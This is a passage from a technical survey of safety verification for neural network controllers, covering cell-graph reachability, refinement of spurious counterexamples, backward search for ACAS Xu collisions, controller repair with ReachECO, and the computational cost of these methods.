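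An analyst could settle much of the question by running the cell method on the larger networks and checking whether any counterexample region overlaps a reachable cell. Regions that no run can enter would be harmless in normal operation, but they would still matter if the system were switched on late or an intruder appeared suddenly at close range.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on these aircraft systems often does not prove closed-loop safety over the full range of starting states. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition still used the ten original properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. These properties concern single decisions rather than whole encounters. The separate reachability competition includes a closed-loop VerticalCAS problem, but only for small sets of starting states.

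Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead compare each VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS network with its score table at every grid point and store the correct advisory in a list wherever the two disagree. During flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if there is no entry. On average, the networks alone match 99.65% of the HorizontalCAS table and 97.77% of the VerticalCAS table. With the lists, the system matches the tables at every grid point.

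This satisfies a regulator who treats the table as the specification, but it does not prove that the table is safe. In the ACAS sXu study with δ = 0.1, a controller that copied the table perfectly would not have had the guarantee that the network had.

Christensen and colleagues also measure how much the open systems differ from the real ones. Their version of HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, the equal-speed case in which Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety. The standards for ACAS Xu cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots for each aircraft. A table for that range would need about 1.2 billion states in each of its parts, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. It would also include many intruders faster than the aircraft trying to avoid them.

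## What a failed proof means, and how to sharpen the bounds

A failed proof can mean either that the controller is faulty or that the bounds are too loose. You can't tell which from the graph alone, because in both cases it contains a path to a collision or a cycle outside the goal. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety for two equally fast aircraft, but that doesn't show the aircraft would ever collide. For Irfan and colleagues' small-drone networks, loose bounds were clearly the cause, since the same networks could be proved safe with a finer grid.

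### Paths that no run follows

A spurious counterexample is a path through the model that leads to an error, although no run of the real system follows it. The term comes from software verification, where tools also group a program's states into fewer abstract ones.

The usual remedy there is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). As *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes it, the tool searches a coarse model for a path to an error. If it finds none, the program is safe. If it finds one, it checks whether the real program can follow that path. If it can, the path is a genuine bug. Otherwise the tool refines the model to remove the path and searches again. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes refinement as splitting abstract states. Removing a path generally requires splitting several states, and paths of other lengths may remain for later rounds.

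In the cell method, the cells are the abstract states. A path is genuine if a run from some starting point in the first cell passes through all the later cells in order. Simulating a few thousand starting points may find such a run. To prove that none exists, a solver has to handle one copy of the network and the dynamics for every step, which soon becomes too slow. Testing the arrows of the path one at a time is often quicker.

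### Finding the source of the excess

The graph allows more than the system does for three reasons: action sets pair commands with the wrong states, one-step bounds are wider than the true image, and the algorithm rounds outward to whole cells. Take an arrow on the suspicious path that leads from cell S to cell S' under action a. These questions show what to blame:

1. Does action a take any state in S to S', whatever the network would command there? If not, the one-step bounds are too loose.
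2. Does the network give a at any of the states that a takes to S'? If not, the action set is to blame.
3. If every arrow on the path passes both tests, does any run follow the whole path? If not, the excess comes from rounding outward, which discards the state's position within its cell.

In the worked mountain car example, the next-state box touches one cell that no car can reach in a single step. The one-step bounds are too loose, and replacing the box with the polygon removes the arrow to that cell. In the cell at the bottom of the valley, the network always pushes in the direction of motion, so the arrows that only a push against the motion could produce come from the action set. The quantity x that falls by 0.1 per step passes the first two tests everywhere, so its impossible two-step path from 5–6 to 3–4 comes from rounding outward.

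A random sample of states from the cell is good enough for this kind of diagnosis. If the sample misses a state that would have changed the diagnosis, the analyst may refine the wrong thing, but the next proof will still be sound.

### The mountain car with an unreliable engine

Julian and Kochenderfer measured the gap between proof and simulation by repeating the arrival proof with larger and larger disturbance bounds w. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs from random starts with each of two kinds of disturbance and recorded the longest time to the goal. In one set of runs, the disturbance always opposed the command at full strength, so the engine delivered only 1 − w of its normal push. In the other, the disturbance was a random number between −w and w, redrawn at each step.

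The proof succeeded up to w = 0.25. The simulated cars still arrived under the opposing disturbance when its level was below 0.5. With random disturbances, the longest arrival time was the same at every level.

Let w* be the largest disturbance bound at which every start reaches the goal. A sound proof at 0.25 shows that w* is at least 0.25. A single simulated failure at some level shows that w* is below that level. So w* lies between the highest level with a proof and the lowest level with a failure, here between 0.25 and about 0.5. The successful simulations in between don't narrow this range, because they cover only 10,000 starts and one rule for the disturbance.

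That rule is not always the worst one. Suppose the car is at rest at p = 0.4 and the network pushes right. Gravity reduces the velocity by 0.00091 per step. A disturbance of −0.396 reduces the engine's push to the same amount, so the car stands still forever. If w is 0.45 and the disturbance opposes the engine at full strength, the car rolls back and gets another run-up, so the weaker disturbance does more harm here.

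So if the network pushes right from rest at 0.4, w* is below 0.4, and no grid could extend the proof to 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer used fine cells in that area because a car pushing right there climbs only slowly, which suggests that the network does push right. They attribute part of the gap to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it. This calculation suggests that another part is a real weakness that the simulations missed.

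Random disturbances have little effect because they cancel out. With w = 0.5, the average error over 50 steps is typically about 0.04, so the engine usually delivers 96% to 104% of its push over that time. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that a safety proof needs firm limits on the disturbance, because the proof has to rule out even very improbable failures.

### Splitting cells with several actions

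Cells with several actions lie on the network's decision boundaries. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues present an adaptive method that makes cells small there and leaves them large elsewhere. It starts with a single cell that covers the whole state space and uses a verifier to find which actions the network can give in that cell. If there is more than one action and the cell is larger than a chosen minimum size, the method splits the cell and repeats the query on the pieces. A piece cannot have an action that the larger cell lacked, so the verifier only has to check the actions found in the larger cell.

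A faster version, called informed splitting, first runs the network at the cell's corners. If the commands differ, the cell must have more than one action, so the program can split it without calling the verifier. It splits only in the directions in which neighboring corners have different commands. If all the commands are the same, the verifier still has to check the interior.

Katz, Julian and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS networks with the intruder descending at a fixed 90 feet per second. Checking a uniform grid of minimum-size cells took 236 seconds. Adaptive splitting in all directions took 22 seconds, and informed splitting took 5.5.

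This method reduces the excess from action sets but cannot remove it, because a minimum-size cell on a boundary keeps its several actions. It also does not reduce the large next-state regions of large cells with a single action. In the mountain car problem, many such cells would lead back to themselves, so Julian and Kochenderfer's rule of splitting those cells would still be necessary.

The effect shows up in the second half of the study, which puts an upper limit P(S) on the probability that a run starting in cell S ends in a near midair collision. Dangerous cells have P = 1. For the others,

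P(S) = the largest value, over all actions in A_S, of p₁M₁ + p₂M₂ + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the action's possible outcomes, such as a weak or a strong acceleration. The next-state region for the first outcome touches one or more cells, and M₁ is the highest P among them. M₂ and so on are defined the same way for the other outcomes.

The formula takes the worst case twice, over actions and over touched cells, and the program measures how much each choice matters:

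- The action range is the difference between the highest and the lowest value that the actions in A_S give. If it is large, the action set may be adding a lot of excess.
- The transition range is the largest difference in P between two cells that the same outcome touches. If it is large, the likely causes are loose one-step bounds and outward rounding, which this number does not separate.

If one outcome touches cells with P between 0.03 and 0.13, for example, and the cells for every other outcome differ by less, the transition range is 0.10. The program splits a cell when either range exceeds a threshold. The table gives the highest P at 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, again with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second:

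| Cells the program splits | Number of cells | Highest P |
|---|---|---|
| Those with several actions | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also those with a transition range above 0.5 | 690,000 | 1.0 |
| Also those with a transition range above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Also those with a transition range above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also those with an action range above 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

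Splitting by actions alone gave an uninformative limit of 1.0. Nearly all the improvement came from the transition range. Adding the action range made the calculation take four times as long and lowered the limit only slightly, probably because the first stage had already dealt with most of the boundaries. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million of them.

With the intruder's climb rate free to vary, the highest bound on the probability was 0.0605. It was this high partly because of how the pilot was modeled. After an order to climb or descend, the model pilot follows the previous advisory instead of the current one and has a 20% chance each second of accelerating the wrong way. Katz, Julian and colleagues ran simulations from various starting points, 1,000 from each, and got similar but somewhat lower probabilities, so the bounds are fairly tight. An early use of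 the method exposed an error in how they had generated the networks, so some failures did come from the controller.

### Choosing where to refine

Splitting a cell reduces its action set and tightens its one-step bounds, but the error from rounding outward depends on the cells reached next. If a small cell's next-state region lands in a large cell, rounding loses most of the precision after one step. If rounding is the cause, the analyst should split the later cells on the path or compute several steps before rounding.

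Simulations can guide the choice of what to split. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes a method that divides the set of starts instead of the whole state space. It simulates random starts and records the range of states they reach at each step. It then bisects the piece of the starting set whose computed reachable set extends farthest beyond the simulated one. Once a piece's reachable set lies within the simulated range at every step, splitting it further would not tighten the overall bounds. The method in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) instead uses the safety requirement. It refines a reachable set only where that is necessary to prove safety, so bounds far from any danger can stay loose.

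Cells can also be ellipsoids. *Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells* (Calbert, Egidio and Jungers, 2024) builds them backward from a goal, making each one as large as possible while ensuring that every state in it moves into the next. Each cell then has exactly one successor, which removes the excess from outward rounding. The remaining excess comes mainly from replacing the curved dynamics with straight-line formulas, and the bound on that error grows with the square of the cell's size. But this method designs the controller together with the cells, so it can adjust the commands to make the states fit. An analyst can't do that with a finished network.

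Extra polygon directions reduce only the excess from one-step bounds. Programs can find these directions automatically. Entesari and Fazlyab derive them from the network's weights and limit their number by dropping any that are nearly the same, within about 11 degrees in their experiments. Extra directions would help little for the mountain car, because the polygon already fits closely and rounding outward adds far more excess.

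All refinement gets harder near the edge of the region where safety is still possible. If a car can only just stop in time, even a small approximation error can make the proof fail. Teuber and colleagues argue that such errors prevent earlier closed-loop tools from proving safety over unlimited time for every state from which a controller could still keep the system safe.

### Working back from a collision

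An analyst who suspects the controller needs a real failure, and cell graphs are poor at producing one. Bak and Tran developed a method called quantized backreachability, which searches for real collisions and can also prove safety. It analyzes the system with states rounded to a grid, which gives each grid box a single command, and works backward:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
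2. For each set, compute all the states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on the grid boxes that these earlier states touch, and keep only the states for which the advisory matches.
4. Repeat with the remaining states until none are left or the intruder is more than 60,760 feet away, beyond the system's range, where an encounter can begin.

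If no states remain for any set, the rounded system is safe. If the search goes beyond the system's range, the rounded system has a collision.

At a fixed turn rate, the positions and velocities one second earlier are linear functions of the present ones, so the program can compute the earlier set exactly. It cuts this set along the grid lines and discards the parts where the advisory is wrong. It never enlarges a part to a whole box, so outward rounding adds no extra states.

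A collision in the rounded system may not happen in the original. To check, Bak and Tran take a point from the starting set and replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, the program halves the rounding step for position, speed and heading in turn and tries again.

Bak and Tran proved that this refinement ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. Suppose all the starting states in a small ball receive the same advisories and end in a collision. Their final states then fill a region of nonzero size. Once the sets of collision states are small enough, one of them fits inside that region, and every starting state traced back from it is a real counterexample. If real collisions occur only at isolated points, the argument relies on computers storing numbers with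 finitely many digits, and the rounding might have to become impractically fine.

### Collisions in the early ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran applied the method to the 45 networks built for the ACAS Xu prototype. They assumed, in the system's favor, that the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly. The own aircraft can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and angles to 1.5 degrees gave about 1.27 million sets of collision states.

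The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the replays on the original networks also ended in collisions. Four of the cases, two of them from later searches over narrower speed ranges, are:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still collide |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the own aircraft back into the intruder's path |
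| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps ordering a right turn in the last seconds |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying, because the system causes the collision. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. Designers often judge such systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions.

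In the last case, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the own aircraft, and the measured bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder's real position has hardly changed, but one of the network's inputs has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the own aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved the system safe for any intruder speed in the range, with rounding to 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof failed for own-aircraft speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and with finer rounding they found the real collision at 964 feet per second.

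The proof covers only the system with rounding, and only at whole seconds. The original networks receive exact values and may give a different advisory near a decision boundary, so they have no guarantee even above 1,000 feet per second. The collisions, however, are failures of the original networks. They are strong evidence against those networks because the assumptions were so favorable, but they don't show that the finished ACAS Xu has the same faults.

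Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the aircraft starting at different altitudes. Batches at the same altitude averaged 17.07 collisions, about one in 88,000 encounters. Batches with different starting altitudes averaged 0.07, about one in 21 million.

The simulations also missed whole ranges of speed. In the same-altitude collisions, the intruder never flew slower than 928 feet per second and the own aircraft never faster than 452. The backward search found same-altitude collisions with an intruder at 390 and with an own aircraft at 882. (Bak and Tran write that the simulated collisions mostly had a slow intruder and a fast own aircraft, but their averages, 998 for the intruder and 133 for the own aircraft, show the reverse.)

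### Repairing the controller

Once an analyst has found a failure, the obvious repair is to forbid the last command before the crash. That is often too late, for example when a car is already going too fast to stop. Retraining the network can remove the failure but may introduce new ones elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues instead use the failed analysis to change the command in selected cells. Their procedure, ReachECO, requires a controller that gives only one command per cell, and it works as follows:

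1. Follow boxes of states forward until the controller's command could take one of them into danger.
2. Check whether the failure is spurious. To save time, the program merges boxes that lie in the same cell, so it recomputes the last step without merging. If the failure disappears, the program stops merging at that point and continues.
3. Look for another command that keeps the whole box safe. If there is none, go back one step and look for commands that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
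4. Choose one command per cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, and stay close to the original commands.
5. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The search in step 3 resembles a game against an opponent because the first command may leave the system in any of several boxes, and each box needs its own safe command. The program also records states from which no command prevents a crash, so later searches can stop as soon as they reach one. In a cruise-control test, recording these states reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 29.

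Separate repairs may require different commands in the same cell. The program then searches further back in time for a repair that avoids the conflict.

Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for a chosen number of steps, or for unlimited time if the reachable set stops growing. They also proved that the procedure always ends, though it may return "unknown". If it tries every command, it finds a repair whenever some choice of one command per cell would pass the analysis without merging. This last guarantee is mostly theoretical, because trying every command takes too long when a repair requires looking many steps ahead. Looser bounds also weaken the guarantee, because fewer controllers pass the analysis. All three tests involve systems with few state variables.

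In the cruise-control test, a car approaches a slower one. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time from about 96% of the states in the tested range where braking can still prevent a crash. It took 19 seconds on average and changed the command in 12.6% of the cells, mostly close to the point where braking becomes too late. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining on the failures also led to proofs, but it changed between 48% and 97% of the commands, and the program had to be given in advance the states where a crash was unavoidable.

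The second test was a version of the spacecraft docking problem that the tools in the annual competition have failed to solve. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set of starting states than the competition does, but with three controllers of their own whose output is constant within each cell. ReachECO proved that all three keep the spacecraft safe until it docks, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in 24% of simulated runs from the starting set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

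In the third test, a car has to drive past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Simulated cars almost never enter some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether these cells contained rare real failures or the bounds there were too loose, but the new commands are provably safe in either case.

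## What the computation costs

Finding the action sets usually takes most of the time in the cell method, because every cell requires several calls to a verifier. Following the cells forward takes much less time per cell, but the program may have to repeat it at every time step. The time for both grows with the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Counting the queries

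The analyst asks the verifier about every action in every cell, once for each network that may be in charge there:

queries = cells × actions × networks

For the mountain car this gives 341,523 × 3 × 1, or 1.02 million queries. HorizontalCAS has 74.1 million cells, five advisories and 40 networks, so Julian and Kochenderfer needed 14.8 billion. The table gives the figures from their two 2019 papers. The times are what a single processor would take, and the last column is that time divided by the number of queries.

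| System | Cells | Queries | Verifier | Processor time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 341,523 | 1.02 million | ReluVal | 73 s | 0.07 ms |
| Mountain car | 341,523 | 1.02 million | Reluplex | 57,360 s (16 h) | 56 ms |
| VerticalCAS, first version | 3.65 million | 32.8 million | Reluplex | 175 h | 19 ms |
| VerticalCAS, second version | 653,600 | 52.5 million | ReluVal | 5.54 h | 0.38 ms |
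| HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | 14.8 billion | ReluVal | 227 h | 0.055 ms |

The two cell counts for VerticalCAS are not directly comparable, because only the first includes a separate copy of each cell for each of the nine networks. Without the copies, the first grid had about 405,000 cells, so the second grid was finer.

ReluVal was almost 800 times faster than Reluplex on the mountain car. At 19 milliseconds per query, the HorizontalCAS queries would have taken one processor nine years.

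Julian and Kochenderfer also tested the mountain car network by running it on 100 random states per cell. This took 173 seconds, more than twice as long as ReluVal, and missed an action.

### Why small cells are cheap to check

A finer grid needs more queries, but each query may take less time. ReluVal's formulas are often exact in a small cell, so that a single pass through the network answers the query. ReluVal usually has to split a large cell into smaller pieces.

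If ReluVal has to cut a cell into m pieces before it can rule out an action, it makes one pass on the whole cell and two more after each of the m − 1 splits, for a total of 2m − 1. If the analyst had used the m pieces as cells from the start, m passes would have been enough. For m = 16, that is 16 passes instead of 31. Refining the grid therefore adds no passes as long as the verifier would have had to split the cells anyway. Once a single pass settles almost every query, further refinement no longer reduces the work, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of cells.

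The mountain car grid seems to have been close to that point. The sampling program ran the network about 34 million times, or once every 5 microseconds, so an average ReluVal query took as long as 14 runs of the network. One ReluVal pass computes a lower and an upper formula for each unit, each with three coefficients, so it should take at least as long as six runs. An average query could therefore have included about two passes.

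VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS show the same effect on a larger scale. The second VerticalCAS networks and the HorizontalCAS networks all have three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units, but the HorizontalCAS grid has 113 times as many cells. Each HorizontalCAS network needed 63 times as many queries as a VerticalCAS network but only about nine times as much processor time. The networks represent different functions, so cell size may not explain the whole difference.

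### The price of sensor error

When Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged the HorizontalCAS queries to allow for position errors of 5%, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long. That would be roughly 23,000 processor-hours, or more than two and a half years on one processor.

A rough calculation explains the increase. The grid has about 206,000 position cells for each of its 360 headings. If they cover the full sensor range of 50,000 feet, they are about 200 feet wide on average. At 10,000 feet, a 5% error adds 500 feet on every side, so a query that covered 200 by 200 feet now covers 1,200 by 1,200 feet, or 36 times the area. If ReluVal has to cut this back into pieces of the original size, it needs 71 passes instead of one. Smaller cells would not help, because the 500-foot margin would stay the same.

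Most of this work is repetition, since neighboring queries overlap almost completely. An analyst could avoid it by looking up the action sets from the analysis without sensor error instead of running new queries. The enlarged box lies within the cells it touches, so the union of their action sets contains every command the network can output in the box. The union may also include commands from the parts of those cells outside the box, but only a few, since the cells are small compared with the error.

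### Following the cells forward

The cost of propagation is roughly

reachable cells × actions per cell × steps × cost of finding the touched cells

The last factor depends heavily on the program. The listing in the first 2019 paper compares each next-state region with every cell in the grid. For the mountain car, that would take about 117 billion comparisons in the first step alone. On a regular grid, a program can instead use a region's bounds to calculate which rows and columns the region touches. If the cells differ in size, the program can store them in a search tree, where finding one of 341,523 cells takes about 19 comparisons.

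Julian and Kochenderfer report that propagation for the mountain car took only a couple of seconds. The cells have 344,127 actions in total, so if the program computed each region once and stored the arrows, it spent about 6 microseconds on each region.

Propagation can take longer for HorizontalCAS, which needs a copy of each cell for each of the five previous advisories, 370 million in all. Its reachable sets stopped changing only after 195 steps, so the program may have to visit up to 72 billion cells, five times the number of queries. At one microsecond per visit, this would take 20 hours. Julian and Kochenderfer do not report the actual time, and their 227 hours cover only the action sets.

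Storing the arrows saves time but takes memory. If each HorizontalCAS region touches eight cells, the graph has about 3 billion arrows, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. The same arrows can be reused for every previous advisory, because the motion depends only on the current advisory.

Tracking any additional information multiplies the number of copies. For a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late, the VerticalCAS analysis has to track the last three advisories, so there are 9³ = 729 possible sequences instead of nine. Propagation then takes up to 81 times as much computation, but it requires no new queries because the networks have not changed.

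### Adding state variables

Halving the side of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, where d is the number of state variables. The factor is 4 for the mountain car, 8 for a system with three state variables and 64 for one with six.

Dividing each of six variables into 100 parts gives 10^12 cells. With three actions and one network, the analysis needs 3 × 10^12 queries. At the HorizontalCAS rate of 0.055 milliseconds per query, they would take one processor about five years, or 1,000 processors about two days, which is a lot of computation but feasible. With the five advisories and 40 networks of HorizontalCAS, the queries would take one processor 350 years, or 1,000 processors about four months. Halving the cell width in all six variables would multiply the number of cells by 64 and raise the 350 years to 22,000.

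These estimates are optimistic. HorizontalCAS has 360 divisions in heading and an average of about 450 along each position axis, so a grid with only 100 divisions per variable would have coarser cells, and each query would probably take longer. Formulas in six inputs also have more coefficients than formulas in three.

Extra dimensions also add to the work of propagation by increasing the number of cells each region touches. In d dimensions, a region the size of a cell but not lined up with the grid touches 2^d cells, which is four in two dimensions and 64 in six. With 64 cells per region, each action would give 6.4 × 10^13 arrows, which would fill about 320 terabytes at five bytes each. Recomputing the arrows instead of storing them, at a billion per second, would take 18 hours for one step and about 74 days for 100 steps. If the regions are slightly larger than a cell, they can touch up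 to 3^6 = 729 cells.

### Comparison with quantized backreachability

Bak and Tran tested their backward search from collision states on the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, 200 and 185 feet per second. It finished in 60.6 seconds, which they compare with the 227 processor-hours of the cell method. The search ran on a server with 128 virtual processors, so it may have used up to 2.2 processor-hours, in which case the cell method used about 100 times as much. Dividing 227 hours by 60.6 seconds gives a ratio of about 13,500, but that ignores the number of processors.

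The backward search also handled harder networks, with six hidden layers of 50 units instead of five layers of 25. However, it proved safety only for a system that rounds positions to 250 feet and headings to 1.5 degrees, while the cell method proved safety for the networks without rounding. Both proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight and that the own aircraft makes exact turns. The cell method can reuse its action sets when the turn rates vary, but the backward search needs a fixed turn rate to compute the earlier states exactly.

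Rounding probably accounts for much of the difference. If the HorizontalCAS controller gave only one command in each cell, the analyst could run each network once per cell instead of calling ReluVal five times. At 5 microseconds per run, as for the mountain car network, the roughly 3 billion runs would take about four hours instead of 227.

Searching backward from the collision states also reduces the computation. Bak and Tran needed only 38,400 sets to cover these states: 16 squares of 250 feet, 240 headings, five previous advisories, and two cases for whether the aircraft are already at the same altitude. How far back the search must then go depends on how soon the controller's commands rule out all earlier states.

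The backward search also takes more computation as the number of dimensions grows. When Bak and Tran let both speeds vary, with the own aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200, they had to check 3.7 million sets, which took about 32 minutes, or up to 68 processor-hours. The two additional variables multiplied the number of sets by 96 and the time by about 32.

### Ways to reduce the cost

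The queries are independent, so any number of processors can share them. On 128 processors, the 227 hours for HorizontalCAS would shrink to less than two. But parallel computing only divides the running time by a constant. With 100 divisions per variable, each additional state variable multiplies the number of queries by 100, so 1,000 processors make up for only one and a half additional variables.

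An analyst can also run fewer queries. One ReluVal pass produces formulas for all the scores, so if one action outscores every other throughout the cell, that pass could replace the separate queries for each action. For HorizontalCAS, this could save up to four fifths of the queries.

Coarser cells help where the controller's decisions do not affect safety. For HorizontalCAS, that is everywhere outside the circle that reaches 11,600 feet ahead of the own aircraft and covers less than 2% of the area within sensor range. Outside this circle, the analyst could try large cells whose action sets contain all five advisories, which would need no queries. This would reduce the number of cells by less than 98%, because the original grid was already finer close to the aircraft.

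Controllers that are constant on each cell need no verifier. Kresse and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a cruise control by alternating between verification and retraining, given the exact set of states in which a crash is unavoidable. Repair took an average of 1,760 seconds with ordinary ReLU networks and 25 seconds with controllers constant on cells. The original controllers differed, and both times include retraining, so these times do not measure verification alone.

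Their own repair method, ReachECO, also avoids working through the whole grid by looking up a cell's command only when a set of reachable states enters that cell. The spacecraft docking problem has four state variables and a grid of more than 330 million cells, and the analysis had to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. Even so, no controller took much more than an hour to analyze. Much of the work ran on a graphics processor, so this time is not comparable with the processor-hours of 2019.

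### Small starting sets in many dimensions

Tools that carry a single set forward do not pay for the whole state space. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the problems had between two and twelve state variables, and all tools ran on the same hardware. These are some of the results for CORA:

| Problem | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved | 4.1 s |
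| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved | 412 s |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | proved | 2.3 s |
| Cart and pole, smaller starting set | 4 | proved | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no answer | 95 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved | 5.2 s |
| Drone | 12 | proved | 33 s |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to verification time. The two navigation controllers steer the same robot past the same obstacle, but one took 180 times as long to verify as the other. The designers had trained the slower-to-verify controller on individual states, and CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly. They had trained the other on whole sets of states, which made its behavior easier to bound.

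Twelve variables are manageable because the starting sets are small. The drone starts with six of its variables known exactly and the other six within ranges 0.8 wide. Covering a large region with such small sets brings back the exponential growth. In the competition's version of VerticalCAS, one run covers 4 feet of relative altitude and a single climb rate. CORA would need about 42,000 runs to cover the altitudes and climb rates of the 2019 grid at the same spacing. Its successful proofs took 0.12 to 0.22 seconds each, so the total would be around two hours, compared with 5.54 hours for the action sets in 2019. But those runs would cover only ten steps, one previous advisory and one rule for the pilot's acceleration, and they would leave gaps between the climb rates.

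Graphics processors have made individual runs fast. Shen and Chou bounded the motion of one quadrotor, with 12 state variables, in 0.14 seconds. A swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 variables, took 0.20 seconds for 100 steps. The memory for their formulas grows with the square of the number of variables, but the processor handles the larger matrices in parallel, so the time rose by only 0.06 seconds.

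Splitting the starting set takes little time, for the same reason. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computation took 0.05 seconds with one set and 0.39 seconds with 512 pieces. Splitting narrowed the computed range of the arm's tip in one direction from 0.84 to 0.74. The range across 100,000 simulated runs was 0.48, so splitting removed less than a third of the excess over the simulated range. Cutting the range of each of the 40 variables in half once would give 2^40 pieces, about a trillion.

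The errors also grow over time, even when the computation is fast. When Shen and Chou followed quadrotors with neural network controllers for five times as long as in their main tests, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of the cases. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%.

Fast approximate bounds can also speed up an exact analysis. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that keep an internal memory from step to step. Their exact description of the reachable set needs one yes-or-no variable at every step for each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. Zhang and Xu identify these ReLUs with quick bounds computed on a graphics processor, because solving two optimization problems per ReLU soon takes too long. If the bounds are a little loose,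 the description gets a few unnecessary variables but remains exact.

The number of yes-or-no variables still grows with every step, so Zhang and Xu let the analyst set a limit. The program treats the most important ReLUs exactly and encloses each of the others in a triangle. It ranks the ReLUs by the area of this triangle. For inputs from −1 to 5, the area is 1 × 5 / 2 = 2.5. A higher limit gives tighter sets, but working with them takes more computation.
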